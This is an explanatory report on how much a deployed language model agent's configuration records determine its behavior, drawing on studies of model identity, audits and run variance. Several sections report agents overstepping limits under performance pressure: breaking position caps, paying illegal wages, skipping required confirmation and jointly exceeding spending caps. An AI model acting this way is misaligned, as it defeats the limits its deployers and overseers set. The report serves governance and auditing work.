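# How Much of a Deployed Language Model Agent's Behavior Its Recorded Configuration Determines

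## What a configuration record contains and what it could determine

A language model agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model reads text and produces more text. The software treats some of that output as requests to use tools, such as an email client or a payment system, carries out the requests, and adds the results to what the model reads next. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into the model, which keeps no memory between calls and cannot act by itself, and the harness, the software that runs the loop, passes on the tool calls and manages the text the model sees. Agents are already common in some industries. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) cites the bank BNY, which reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on an internal platform.

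An agent's recorded configuration consists of the files and logs in which the organization deploying it records its model, instructions, connected tools and limits. An auditor or regulator may later treat these records as evidence of how the organization governed the agent. Their value as evidence depends partly on how much of the agent's behavior the configuration determines. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) argue that existing governance frameworks, including the EU AI Act, all assume, without stating it, that an agent's configuration at deployment fixes the constraints it operates under. The way an agent's loop works gives reason to doubt that assumption.

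### One step of the loop

Suppose a manufacturer deploys an agent to handle email from its suppliers and pay their invoices. The agent has four tools, which let it search the mailbox, look up a purchase order, send an email and schedule a payment. Its system prompt, the instructions that the deployer places before any other message, describes the job. Alongside the prompt, the harness loads a policy file, which is a text file of rules. One rule requires the agent to get confirmation from the finance team before paying a supplier whose bank details have changed. Separately, the payment software rejects any single payment above $5,000.

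A supplier emails an invoice for $4,200 with a new account number and a request for same-day payment. The harness first assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read before its next output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this step for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The prompt begins with a system message, tool definitions and a block of instructions. Next come a description of file and network permissions, any further developer instructions, user instructions that the harness gathers from several places, the current working directory and finally the user's request. In the payments agent's context, the supplier's email would come last, after similar material.

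Software then converts the context into tokens, whole numbers that stand for words or fragments of words. From that sequence the model computes a score for every token that could come next, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. Suppose only two continuations matter, one leading to an email to the finance team and the other to an immediate payment, and the email continuation scores higher by 2. At a temperature of 1, the email continuation has a probability of 88% and the payment 12%. At 0.5 the probabilities are 98% and 2%, and at 2 they are 73% and 27%. The serving software, which runs the model, draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the output is complete. At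 a temperature of zero it always takes the top-scoring token, but identical inputs can still give different outputs because of how servers group and compute requests.

Suppose the output is a request to look up the purchase order. The harness parses the request, runs the tool and appends the result, which shows that the order exists and the amount matches. The model then reads everything again, including the new result. In Codex this continues until the model produces a message for the user instead of a tool call. A trajectory is the full sequence of outputs, tool calls and results, and an early draw can alter everything after it. For example, an agent that happens to search the mailbox first might find an old thread in which the supplier announced its change of bank, but if it skipped the search, it would decide without that thread in its context.

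### What the deployer can write down

Each artifact that a deployer can record enters the loop at a particular place.

| Artifact | Where it enters the loop |
|---|---|
| Model name, or weight hash (a short code computed from the file of weights, the numbers that training fixed) | The scores for the next token |
| Serving software and sampling settings | The step from scores to a drawn token |
| System prompt and policy files | The opening part of the context |
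| Tool list and tool descriptions | The context, and the set of requests the harness can interpret |
| Harness version and settings | The order and content of the context, the parsing of outputs, the shortening of long histories, the rule for stopping |
| Memory from earlier sessions | The context |
| Tool permissions and credentials (limits that software outside the model enforces) | Whether a requested call runs |
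| Action log | Nowhere, unless the harness feeds it back; it preserves calls and results after the fact |

Many records include only the model name and the system prompt, which leaves most of this table blank. The harness rows are easy to underrate. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) says a harness sets at least the system prompt, the available actions, the format of observations, the handling of the context window and the rule for stopping. As evidence that these matter, it cites SWE-agent, an early coding agent. SWE-agent's designers made commands and feedback specifically for the model and argued that such interface choices materially shape behavior, so its results can't be attributed to the model's weights alone.

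A deployer cannot always fill in the table. In the OpenAI interface that Bolin describes, the provider's server controls the system message, and the deployer's software controls only the instructions and tools that follow it. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces the history with a shorter list of items, one of which is encrypted. External tool servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents, can change the list of tools during a session. Sampling settings pose a similar but smaller problem. According to OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to models from many providers, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature and two related parameters, so a deployer could accurately record a temperature that has no effect.

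The text on file may also differ from the text the model receives. The harness in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) builds its system prompt at startup from six components: an identity, memory from earlier sessions, guidance on tools, data about the running environment, behavioral rules and skills. A deployer who archives only the behavioral rules is missing the other five. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes user, project and organization settings that combine, so the same agent and model can run under different policies in two departments. An investigator needs the combined settings for a session to know which rules applied.

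### What a complete record would fix

Suppose, though, that the record is complete and accurate. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) puts the agent's contribution to its own behavior in one line:

$$a_t \sim \pi_{\theta,\mathcal{R}}(\cdot \mid c_t)$$

The action at step $t$ is a draw from a probability distribution $\pi$, which depends on the weights $\theta$ and the runtime $\mathcal{R}$ (roughly, the harness), given the context so far, $c_t$. So even here the configuration yields probabilities of actions, and it yields them only once somebody supplies a context. Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, extend this to a whole trajectory $\tau$ of $n$ actions:

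$$P(\tau) = w(x)\; p_0(o_0 \mid x) \prod_{t=0}^{n-1} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\; E(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

In this formula, $w(x)$ is how often task $x$ comes up, $p_0$ gives the probability of what the agent sees first, $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$, and $E$ gives the probability of each response from the environment. For the payments agent, $w$ covers which suppliers write and what they want, and $E$ covers what the order database returns and whether anyone in finance replies before lunch. Only $\pi$ belongs to the agent, and the weights, serving software, prompt, tools and harness together fix at most $\pi$. The distribution over trajectories also depends on $w$, $p_0$ and $E$, which are not in the record. Setting the temperature to zero would concentrate $\pi$ on a single action for each history, but the histories would still depend on $w$, $p_0$ and $E$.

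Comparing two configurations on the same tasks and environment partly avoids the problem, because the terms $w$, $p_0$ and $E$ cancel in the ratio of their probabilities for any given trajectory. A deployer with access to token probabilities could therefore take last month's log and compute how much more or less likely each logged action would be under a new model version. The deployer could not compute the average difference over the trajectories the agent would actually produce in the same way, because that average depends on which histories the agent reaches.

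Fujikawa and colleagues computed the probabilities that 100 open-weight models assigned to the actions in 500 fixed trajectories from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They used these probabilities and the measured results of the other 99 models to predict each model's success rate on other ALFWorld tasks. The predictions correlated with the actual rates at 0.88, compared with 0.63 for predictions from model size. On MiniWoB++, a set of web page tasks, the same probabilities predicted success less well than model size did. A configuration therefore carries information about behavior, but that information transfers unevenly between settings. Extracting it also requires the model itself, because trajectories can't be scored using only the model name in a configuration file.

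### The same agent in a different month

Here, "disposition" means the probability that an agent will act in a given way in given circumstances. A configuration can fix that probability without fixing how often the act occurs, which also depends on how often those circumstances arise.

Take invented numbers for the payments agent. It breaks the rule about changed bank details in 1% of routine tasks and in 40% of pressured ones, say those where a supplier threatens to halt deliveries. If a share $q$ of its tasks are pressured, its overall rate of violations is

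$$(1-q)\times 0.01 + q \times 0.40 = 0.01 + 0.39\,q$$

If 5% of tasks involve pressure, the violation rate is 2.95%. If 40% do, as might happen at the end of a bad quarter, the rate is 16.6%. Over a thousand tasks, violations would rise from about 30 to 166 without anyone editing a file.

Inferring an agent's dispositions from an observed violation rate is harder still. An agent that breaks the rule in 2.95% of all tasks regardless of pressure would produce the same 2.95% rate, but it would get no worse at quarter's end. A jump to 16.6% could come from a change in the suppliers' emails or from a change the provider made to the model. Telling these explanations apart requires logs that show which tasks involved pressure. Testing before deployment can also miss the problem, because an agent with these dispositions has a 37% chance of completing 100 routine test tasks without a violation.

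The numbers above are invented, but the pattern is plausible. Okamoto and colleagues tested twelve models as procurement assistants, with a system prompt that mentioned a state environmental regulation on purchases above $1,000. Suppliers with the required certificate charged at least $5,200, while uncertified ones started at $2,800 and delivered sooner. In one experiment, the researchers compared how the models handled the same request with and without a line of pressure in the employee's message. When the system prompt stated the regulation neutrally and mentioned an unlikely fine, every model complied at most 9% of the time if the employee pleaded about a deadline. Without the plea, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, complied at least 84% of the time in that setting, while Grok 4.1 Fast complied only 8% of the time. Each figure comes from 15 to 25 trials, so small differences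 are meaningless, but sampling noise can't explain a drop from 84% to 9%.

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) isolated the effect of performance pressure over a longer period. Eight models made simulated business decisions over 30 periods, in paired runs that differed only in whether the performance target got harder every ten periods. In the portfolio task, which capped the size of each position, no model broke the cap when the target stayed fixed. When the target rose, the mean violation rate went from zero in the first ten periods to 87.5% in the next ten, once no permitted trade could meet the target. In the wage task, the cost target eventually fell below the legal minimum wage. Five of the eight models then paid illegal wages at least some of the time, while GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-5 never did.

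A single compliance score would misdescribe GPT-5.4, which kept to the wage floor throughout but broke the position cap in every decision it executed from period 11 onward. Separate one-off tests by Ling and colleagues suggest that the choice of circumstances matters even more. None of the eight models made a trade above the cap when a user explicitly asked for one. A deployer who tested only with such requests would have given all eight a perfect score, but two of them exceeded the cap more than 90% of the time when given only a return target.

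Pressure can also reduce violations. In *GAIN* (2026), a benchmark of decisions where a goal conflicts with a norm, offering a personal incentive made language models less likely to deviate from the norm but nearly doubled the rate at which human participants did so. GPT-5 also referred more decisions to a human under pressure, in 54% to 72% of cases compared with 31.3% without it. The direction of the effect should be measured for each model and each kind of pressure.

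The boundary of configuration is also unclear for performance targets. A savings target is part of the recorded configuration if the manufacturer writes it into the system prompt, but it is an input if a manager emails it to the agent, and it may then be stored only in a mailbox.

### Identifying, predicting, limiting

People who ask what a configuration record proves may be asking whether it identifies what ran, whether it predicts what the agent will do, or whether it limits what the agent can do. These questions can have different answers, and much of the confusion about such records seems to come from treating the answer to one as the answer to another.

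Identification means matching the recorded configuration to the effective configuration, the one in force when the agent acted. Hsu and colleagues would identify a deployment by at least its model and version, harness and policy settings, tools, credentials, operating environment, accountable owner and the time the configuration was in force. Their example of a mismatch is a policy that specifies read-only access while the agent's credential permits writing. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes an automatic check in which software hashes the agent's definition at the start of each task and compares the result with the registered hash. This would catch an edited prompt but miss changes to anything the definition leaves out.

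Even a perfect configuration match predicts little by itself. A forecast also requires measurements of the agent's dispositions and some estimate of the tasks it will face, and even then it only gives how often a behavior will occur. In experiments by Wiedmann and colleagues, about 54% of the variation in scores was between repeated runs of the same configuration.

The effect of a limit can be known without predicting what the model will do. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish prompts, which make bad trajectories less likely but block nothing, from access control, which removes a type of action altogether. If the manufacturer's agent has no payment tool and no other route to the bank, it cannot pay a fraudster, whatever it reads. If it has the tool, it could still break the rule about changed bank details, which is only a sentence in its context, but the $5,000 ceiling applies to every call.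 This difference matters most for actions that cannot be undone, and Hsu and colleagues put moving funds in that category.

But a permission limits only what the software checks, which is usually one action at a time. Nothing in the manufacturer's setup prevents three payments of $4,000 to the same new account. *EAIR* (2026) reports this kind of failure in simulated companies run by several agents, where an agent could approve up to $20 by itself and spending was capped at $40 for the quarter. Spending exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 runs, and in 47 of those, several agents made payments that were each permitted but together exceeded the cap. To enforce it, software outside the agents would have had to keep a running total and refuse any payment that pushed the total over the cap. A limit may also cover fewer tools than a reader would assume. In Codex, as Bolin notes, the sandbox that restricts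 file and network access covers only the built-in tool for running commands, and tools from external servers have to provide their own safeguards. A record with the entry "sandbox enabled" would be accurate but would not show that the sandbox excludes those external tools.

### Who decided what, and when

Suppose the payments agent sends $4,200 to a fraudster. The files from that day show a limit of $5,000 per payment. They do not show that the limit had been $1,000 until the previous Thursday, that a contractor raised it to clear a backlog, or whether the head of finance agreed. An investigator could use the files to explain how the agent was able to make the payment, but not how the company governed the agent, because the same file could result from a considered decision or an oversight.

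Software engineers have an established discipline for this, configuration management, in which they identify the items to be controlled, control changes to them, track their status, and verify and audit the result. Quessadda-Vial (2026), in *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)*, applies it to agents and insists on separating the governed configuration (the intended, versioned one) from any particular execution of it. Kaptein and colleagues propose giving every registered agent an owner, a purpose and a risk class, and treating each change of prompt or tools as a new registration that retires the old one. Their proposal is conceptual and has no experimental results, but it would at least have produced a dated entry for the contractor's change, provided the registered definition included the ceiling.

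Some of the decisions that matter are made while the agent runs. A deployer may record that a person approves every payment, but Hsu and colleagues treat such an entry as a claim to check against the approval log, which shows how long reviewers took, how often they edited a proposal, and how often they refused. Hsu and colleagues classify an agent as more autonomous than its settings suggest if reviewers accept its proposals by reflex. They also describe a test in which someone periodically slips harmless but incorrect proposals into the queue and counts how many the reviewers catch. If a clerk at the manufacturer had accepted 400 payments in a row, each within two seconds, an auditor could reasonably conclude that nobody was reviewing them, even though the approval setting had stayed on.

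## Weight hashes and model names: two months of OpenAI server identifiers

Suppose the manufacturer's record for its payments agent lists the model as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`. In March an auditor tests the agent and finds that it reliably asks the finance team before paying a supplier whose bank details have changed. In May the agent pays a fraudster without asking. Before using the March test as evidence about the May payment, the auditor needs to know that the model name referred to the same system in both months.

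OpenAI offers its models under two kinds of name. A snapshot name includes a date and should always refer to the same version. An alias, such as `gpt-4o`, is a name that OpenAI can point to a newer version. In April 2025, for example, an update made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic in ChatGPT. OpenAI withdrew the update within four days, but the model's name stayed the same throughout. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that researchers who had tested the model days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied. They then examined whether dated names are more dependable.

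Ristea and Mavroudis drew their evidence from `system_fingerprint`, a short string that OpenAI's older chat interface returns with each response. OpenAI says the string identifies the backend configuration that served the request, and advises developers to treat a new value as a sign that the system has changed. Between March 11 and May 10, 2026, the researchers sent 69,600 requests to six model names, in batches of 100. They used one prompt, one seed, one account and one network address, and kept the temperature at zero, so requests to each model name differed only in when they were sent.

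| Model name requested | Distinct identifiers in 11,600 requests | Share of the commonest identifier |
|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` | 37 | 18.8% |
| `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | 77 | 14.8% |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | 129 | 10.2% |
| `gpt-4o` (alias) | 137 | 10.4% |
| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | 163 | 8.4% |
| `gpt-4.1` (alias) | 223 | 7.2% |

Even for the model name whose server identifier varied least, two requests picked at random from the two months would share an identifier at most 18.8% of the time. A developer who followed OpenAI's advice would have seen signs of change almost constantly.

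### Stable references and bound claims

Ristea and Mavroudis write $r(i;c)$ for the configuration that an identifier $i$ leads to in circumstances $c$. Let $C$ be all the circumstances in which people want to rely on the identifier, such as a period of time, a region or a group of users. The identifier is a stable reference over $C$ if a single configuration $s$ satisfies

$$r(i;c) = s \quad \text{for every } c \in C$$

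A claim about a system is "bound" if its identifier refers to a configuration and is stable across the circumstances in which people will use the claim. An unbound claim may be true of the tested system, but nobody can later tell from the identifier which system that was. The auditor's finding about the payments agent is bound only if `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` referred to one configuration from March through May.

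Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, has references of differing stability. A commit hash is computed from the content, so it always refers to the same content. A tag marks a release and by convention stays fixed, although its owner can move it, while a branch is designed to move. A dated model snapshot is like a tag, because its stability depends on the provider keeping a promise not to change it.

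The definition usefully distinguishes a false claim from one that no longer has a definite subject, but it is very strict if taken literally. Ristea and Mavroudis count hardware, routing and serving software as parts of a configuration, along with weights, prompts and safety filters, so moving a request to a different kind of server could unbind every earlier claim about the model. They soften this by calling a reference unstable only when it leads to "materially different" configurations. Their data cannot show whether the configurations behind OpenAI's identifiers differed materially.

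### What a changed identifier shows

The study reports only the identifiers and does not compare the accompanying outputs. OpenAI has not published what goes into an identifier, so a new value could equally mean new weights, a software patch, or a different group of machines. OpenAI's documentation now marks the field as deprecated, and its newer API omits it.

The May and November 2024 snapshots of GPT-4o shared no identifiers with any other model name, so the identifiers seem to depend on the model version and are not random labels for individual requests. The alias `gpt-4o` shared 121 of its 137 identifiers with the August 2024 snapshot, which fits OpenAI's documentation of where the alias pointed. The alias `gpt-4.1` shared 156 identifiers with its dated snapshot, but it also returned 67 that the snapshot never did, while the snapshot returned only 7 that the alias did not. Equal numbers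 of requests to the same pool of servers should have produced similar numbers of unshared identifiers. The alias therefore probably reached some servers or settings that the dated name did not, although the identifiers don't show whether a user would have noticed a difference.

The simplest explanation is that each snapshot ran on many slightly different server setups, which OpenAI kept changing. The weights could have stayed the same for the whole two months. The data clearly support Ristea and Mavroudis's conclusion that the field cannot serve as a stable reference, but don't show that a March evaluation of a dated snapshot had stopped applying by May. When Ristea and Mavroudis discuss how outsiders could test a model, they treat this variation as noise that a good test should not mistake for a change of model.

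In a modest extension of the study, the researchers could have saved the text of each response and checked whether responses differed more between identifiers than within the same one. A single prompt at temperature zero might miss such differences, so they would have needed a range of prompts, including some where the model was nearly evenly split between answers. For the payments agent, the relevant prompts would be invoices with changed bank details, repeated enough times to estimate how often the agent skips the confirmation under each identifier.

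### What a weight hash proves

A deployer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can record a hash of the weights file instead of relying on a name. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Flipping one bit anywhere in the file changes about half of the bits in the hash. The function is designed to make it infeasible to construct two different files with the same hash. If the manufacturer and the auditor compute the same hash from their copies, they can conclude that they have the same file without trusting anybody's label. In Ristea and Mavroudis's terms, the hash is stable by construction.

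This sensitivity also produces false alarms. Saving the same weights in another file format, splitting them across several files, or correcting a typo in the file's description changes the hash, although the model's outputs need not change. Someone has to investigate a mismatch to find out what changed.

A matching hash also leaves much unknown about the running model, because it identifies only the file on disk. The server may quantize the weights as it loads them, which means rounding them to fewer bits. If a group of weights ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, 8 bits allow 256 evenly spaced values, and a weight of 0.123 becomes about 0.1235. With 4 bits there are only 16 values, and the same weight becomes 0.1. Providers have an obvious reason to quantize, since a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per weight but only 35 at 4 bits. This rounding doesn't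 change the file, so the hash still matches even though the model computes with different numbers. The hash also doesn't cover the system prompt, the sampling settings or the serving software. And unless the serving software computes the hash when it loads the file and logs the result, the record may contain the hash of a file that the server never used.

A model's hash does not reveal its dispositions. Two models that differ in a single bit have unrelated hashes, and a cautious model's hash looks no different from a reckless one's. But a hash can link test results to weights. If the auditor measured how often the agent skipped confirmation and recorded the hash with the results, a later investigator with the same file would know which weights the results concern. Even then, a matching hash does not rule out behavior that somebody deliberately trained into the model to appear only on certain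 inputs. Ristea and Mavroudis describe owners who train such responses into their models as hidden ownership marks, designed to survive later fine-tuning and quantization.

### Testing hosted models from outside

Most customers of a hosted model never see the weights file. They can only send prompts and study the responses. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, showed that this can be enough to catch a discrepancy. In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses to which customers send requests) from nine providers, all advertising one of four Llama models whose weights Meta had published. They collected about ten completions for each of 20 to 25 prompts from the endpoint, and as many from their own copy of the weights. Their measure of the distance between the two sources is

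$$D = \mathbb{E}\,[k(y_P, y_P')] + \mathbb{E}\,[k(y_Q, y_Q')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,[k(y_P, y_Q)]$$

Here $y_P$ and $y_P'$ are two completions of the same prompt from the reference model, $y_Q$ and $y_Q'$ are two from the endpoint, and $k$ is the number of positions at which a pair of completions has the same character. If both sources run the same model, completions from different sources are as similar as completions from the same source, and $D$ is close to zero. The researchers flagged an endpoint only when $D$ was too large to be explained by chance against both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights.

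The tests flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints. At the 1% false-alarm rate used, chance would account for fewer than one. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and one of them differed from Meta's Llama-3 8B about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. A failure could result from quantization, a watermark, a badly implemented sampling setting or a swapped model, and the test can't tell which. A pass isn't conclusive either. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, was the only provider to disclose quantization, and it passed every test. Either the test missed the quantization or the tested endpoints didn't use it.

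*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports weaker results from the same kind of test. Gao and colleagues had reported a median detection rate of 77.4% in simulations that included quantized and watermarked models. Cai and colleagues detected 8-bit quantization in smaller models less than 20% of the time. For larger models, detection fell to about the false-alarm rate when only a fifth of the responses came from the quantized version. They also trained classifiers to tell four models' text from that of their 8-bit versions, but the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Comparing outputs word for word doesn't work either. With sampling switched off, commercial endpoints never exactly matched the researchers' own copies over 100 prompts, because of numerical differences between machines and software.

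Quantization that escapes detection may also have little effect on benchmark scores. Llama-3 70B answered 78.2% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and its 8-bit version answered 77.8%. The 8B model's score on mathematics problems dropped more, from 20.4% to 15.2%. None of these scores measures whether an agent follows a rule about bank details, so a deployer who cares about that would have to test the quantized model on it directly.

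### Cheaper and more sensitive tests

Log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model assigns to its output tokens, give a much stronger signal of a change in the model than text does. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) detected one step of fine-tuning from the log probabilities of a single output token. But when Cai and colleagues surveyed 11 providers in March 2025, Anthropic, Mistral, Amazon Bedrock and Nebius did not return log probabilities.

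In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) get similar sensitivity from text alone by searching for prompts on which two first tokens tie for the top score. If a small change to the model raises one of those scores by 0.05, the formula in the previous section gives a shift from 50–50 to only about 51–49 at a temperature of 1, which would take thousands of samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, the split moves to about 99–1, and a handful of samples will usually show that one of the tokens has almost stopped appearing.

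They monitored 53 inexpensive endpoints for 23 days in this way and found lasting changes in eight. One has a documented explanation. On January 29, 2026, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many weights. The redirect appeared in the company's public changelog, but a deployer who had recorded only the old name, version number included, would have had a false record from that day on. The redirect is evidence that a precise-looking name can stop referring to the model it originally named. It is considerably better evidence than the OpenAI identifiers because both the outputs and the provider's documentation confirm the change.

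Detecting a change does not identify the model now running. To identify it, researchers have used the fact that language models are bad at choosing at random. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models, in four languages, for random choices such as a number between 1 and 100. In English, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while GPT-4o mostly alternated between 42, 37 and 57. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, comparing these answer patterns wrongly rejects 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepts 7.3% of impostors.

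Bruckner also compared 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model. In ten pairs, the providers' answers differed more than those of the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. These differences are a reason to investigate, but updated weights or quantization that the model's developer had approved could explain them.

In October 2026, Miao, Huang and colleagues turned this idea into a formal test in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* They have an endpoint choose 50 times from each of five lists of options, such as letters or colors, and compare the counts with 1,000 stored answers per list from a trusted endpoint. For the four models on which they varied the number of requests, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time when the endpoint either served the claimed model under standard settings or replaced it completely with another.

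The test can also fail an endpoint whose model has not changed. When Miao and colleagues kept DeepSeek Flash and only added an instruction, such as to answer in lowercase, the endpoint failed at least 99% of audits. Those failures are false alarms if the audit is meant to catch a provider swapping models, but they are arguably correct if it is meant to check a configuration record, since an undisclosed system prompt also departs from the record.

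A provider could also replace the model for only some requests. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed their test for this case while at TokenRhythm Technologies. They run the claimed model themselves and measure how surprising it finds each response:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

For the token at position $t$, $s_t$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gives it, $H_t$ is the average of $s_t$ over the tokens the model itself would produce there, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance. A different temperature or a sampling penalty shifts the scores of all responses together, so the researchers first adjust the assumed temperature until the scores center on zero. They then count the responses that score above 3. In one case they allowed up to seven of these in 200, because honest endpoints with unusual settings could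 produce that many.

With 200 requests, the test detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and it flagged each of 26 honest endpoints in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. But on long responses, it almost never detected when Qwen3.6-27B, as served by its developer, replaced its successor Qwen3.8-27B. Endpoints with 4-bit weights passed the test on short responses.

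| Test | What can trigger it | What the auditor has to trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Other weights, precision, watermark or settings | A copy of the published weights | Under $1 per audit |
| Chauvin and colleagues | Any change since a baseline, including in serving software | Only earlier samples from the same endpoint | About $0.52 per endpoint per year, checking hourly |
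| Bruckner | A different model, sometimes different serving | A reference endpoint, such as the developer's own | At most a few cents for 240 requests |
| Miao and colleagues | A different model, prompt or settings | A reference endpoint | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit |
| Mei and colleagues | Another model answering some of the requests | A copy of the weights, run on the auditor's hardware | Under $0.16 per audit, plus 2 to 8 minutes of GPU time |

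Cost is no longer the obstacle to checking a model, but finding a trusted endpoint to compare it against is a harder problem. For a model that only OpenAI serves, that endpoint is OpenAI's own, so an outsider can check whether the model has changed since March but not whether it was the advertised model in March.

A dishonest provider could also recognize the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Fixed questions about letters and colors would be easy to recognize once published. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping some prompts private and replacing them regularly, which makes cheating harder, though still possible, because an endpoint that passes on the public prompts but fails on the private ones can be caught.

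### Hardware attestation

Attestation lets a customer verify which model is running without guessing from its outputs. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the provider's other software cannot read or alter. At startup, the system hashes the software and weights, and the hardware signs a report of the hashes. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones. A key tied to that report then signs each response. In principle, the customer could detect substitution of even a small share of requests, because a response from any other configuration would lack a valid signature.

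The slowdown is modest. Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3 8B on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without this protection. With a single request at a time, throughput fell from 117 to 99 tokens per second. With 64 at once, which is closer to how a commercial provider operates, it fell from 971 to 943, or about 3%. Cryptographic proofs of the computation would not rely on special hardware, but Cai and colleagues judged their overhead substantial for large language models.

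Attestation still requires the customer to trust others, mainly the chip manufacturer. Ristea and Mavroudis add that the provider must set up the system honestly, and that attestation offers no protection from a provider who controls the whole attestation process. They also write that the key management needed to run attestation for AI at commercial scale does not yet exist. Attestation also requires the provider's cooperation, which a statistical test does not.

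If attestation had been available, it would have helped the auditor of the payments agent even without access to OpenAI's weights. The auditor could have saved the signed measurements with the March test results and compared them with those attached to the May payment. A match would have shown that the model and the attested serving software were the same in both months. But an attested measurement, like any other hash, changes with even a small change to its input. If OpenAI had patched its serving software in April, the measurements would have differed, and someone would have had to decide whether the patch mattered or run the March test again.

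## The same configuration run again: agents on scientific tasks

Suppose the signed measurements match, so the auditor knows that the payments agent ran on the same model and serving software in March and in May. The agent could still have handled the same invoice differently in the two months, because each run samples from a distribution of possible behaviors. To use the March test, the auditor needs to know how much an agent's results vary when its configuration stays the same. Wiedmann and colleagues measured this by running hundreds of configurations five times each, which let them compare the effect of changing a configuration with the effect of repeating it.

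### Four tasks and 432 configurations

The agents worked on four scientific tasks. They estimated the redshift of 20 galaxies from images, identified which of 613 stretches of human DNA were promoters (regions where the reading of a gene begins), predicted how 300 RNA molecules fold, and answered 152 multiple-choice questions about astronomy. Each task had a published specialist model, and the agent had to find it in its sandbox, work out how to use it and write the code to run it. For the astronomy questions, the specialist was weaker than the agent's own language model, so the best choice was to ignore it.

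The researchers varied five parts of the configuration:

- the information given, from a bare task description to a full recipe (four levels)
- whether the model wrote out its reasoning and kept it in context (three levels)
- how strongly the prompt asked the agent to verify its answer (four levels)
- the time limit, which was 5, 10 or 20 minutes
- the language model, one of three sizes of Qwen3.5

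This gives 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 432 configurations. With five runs of each on every task, the main experiment had 8,640 runs.

To put different tasks on one scale, they calculated how much of the gap between the language model alone and the specialist the agent had closed:

$$G = \frac{S - B}{R - B}$$

Here $S$ is the agent's score, $B$ is the score of the language model answering without tools, and $R$ is the specialist's score. On the promoter task, $B$ was −0.03 and $R$ was 0.746, so an agent that scored 0.60 closed 81% of the gap. The measure makes sense only where the specialist outscores the language model without tools, which excludes the astronomy questions. The study's headline figure therefore uses only three tasks.

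About 19% of runs timed out without submitting anything and received no score. Others submitted answers barely better than a trivial guess. The researchers counted a run as a genuine attempt only if it beat the score of a trivial guess by a set margin, and more than half of the completed runs on the redshift task did not.

### Dividing the variance

The variance of the scores has two parts. One part lies between configurations, because some configurations do better on average than others. The other lies within them, because repeated runs of one configuration give different scores. The intraclass correlation is the share that lies between:

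$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Suppose the manufacturer scores two versions of its payments agent out of 100, with three runs each. Version A scores 60, 70 and 80, and version B scores 80, 90 and 100. The variance within each version is 100. The two averages, 70 and 90, have a variance of 200, but averages of three runs would differ a little by chance even if the versions were identical. Subtracting 100/3 to correct for this leaves about 167. Differences between versions therefore account for 167/267, or 62.5%, of the total variance, and run-to-run variation accounts for the other 37.5%.

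In the scientific tasks, 46.1% of the variance among genuine attempts lay between configurations and 53.9% within them. When Wiedmann and colleagues included every completed run, the within-configuration share rose to about 61%, partly because the calculation squares each deviation and so gives a few disastrous runs a lot of weight. The 53.9% figure excludes some runs based on their outcomes, which the researchers acknowledge can bias the estimate.

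The intraclass correlation also measures how well one run predicts another. The scores from two runs of a randomly chosen configuration have a correlation of about 0.46. Averaging several runs divides the variance within a configuration by the number of runs, so with five runs the configuration would account for 0.461/(0.461 + 0.539/5), or about 81%, of the variance in the averages.

### What the configuration did change

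The information given to the agent had the largest effect on all three tasks. Moving from its worst level to its best changed the average score by 1.5 to 1.9 times the typical spread between repeated runs. Changing the size of the model moved it by 0.2 to 1.3 times that spread. The redshift task shows how much a recipe can do. These are the results with the 20-minute limit, where the specialist's own score was 0.753:

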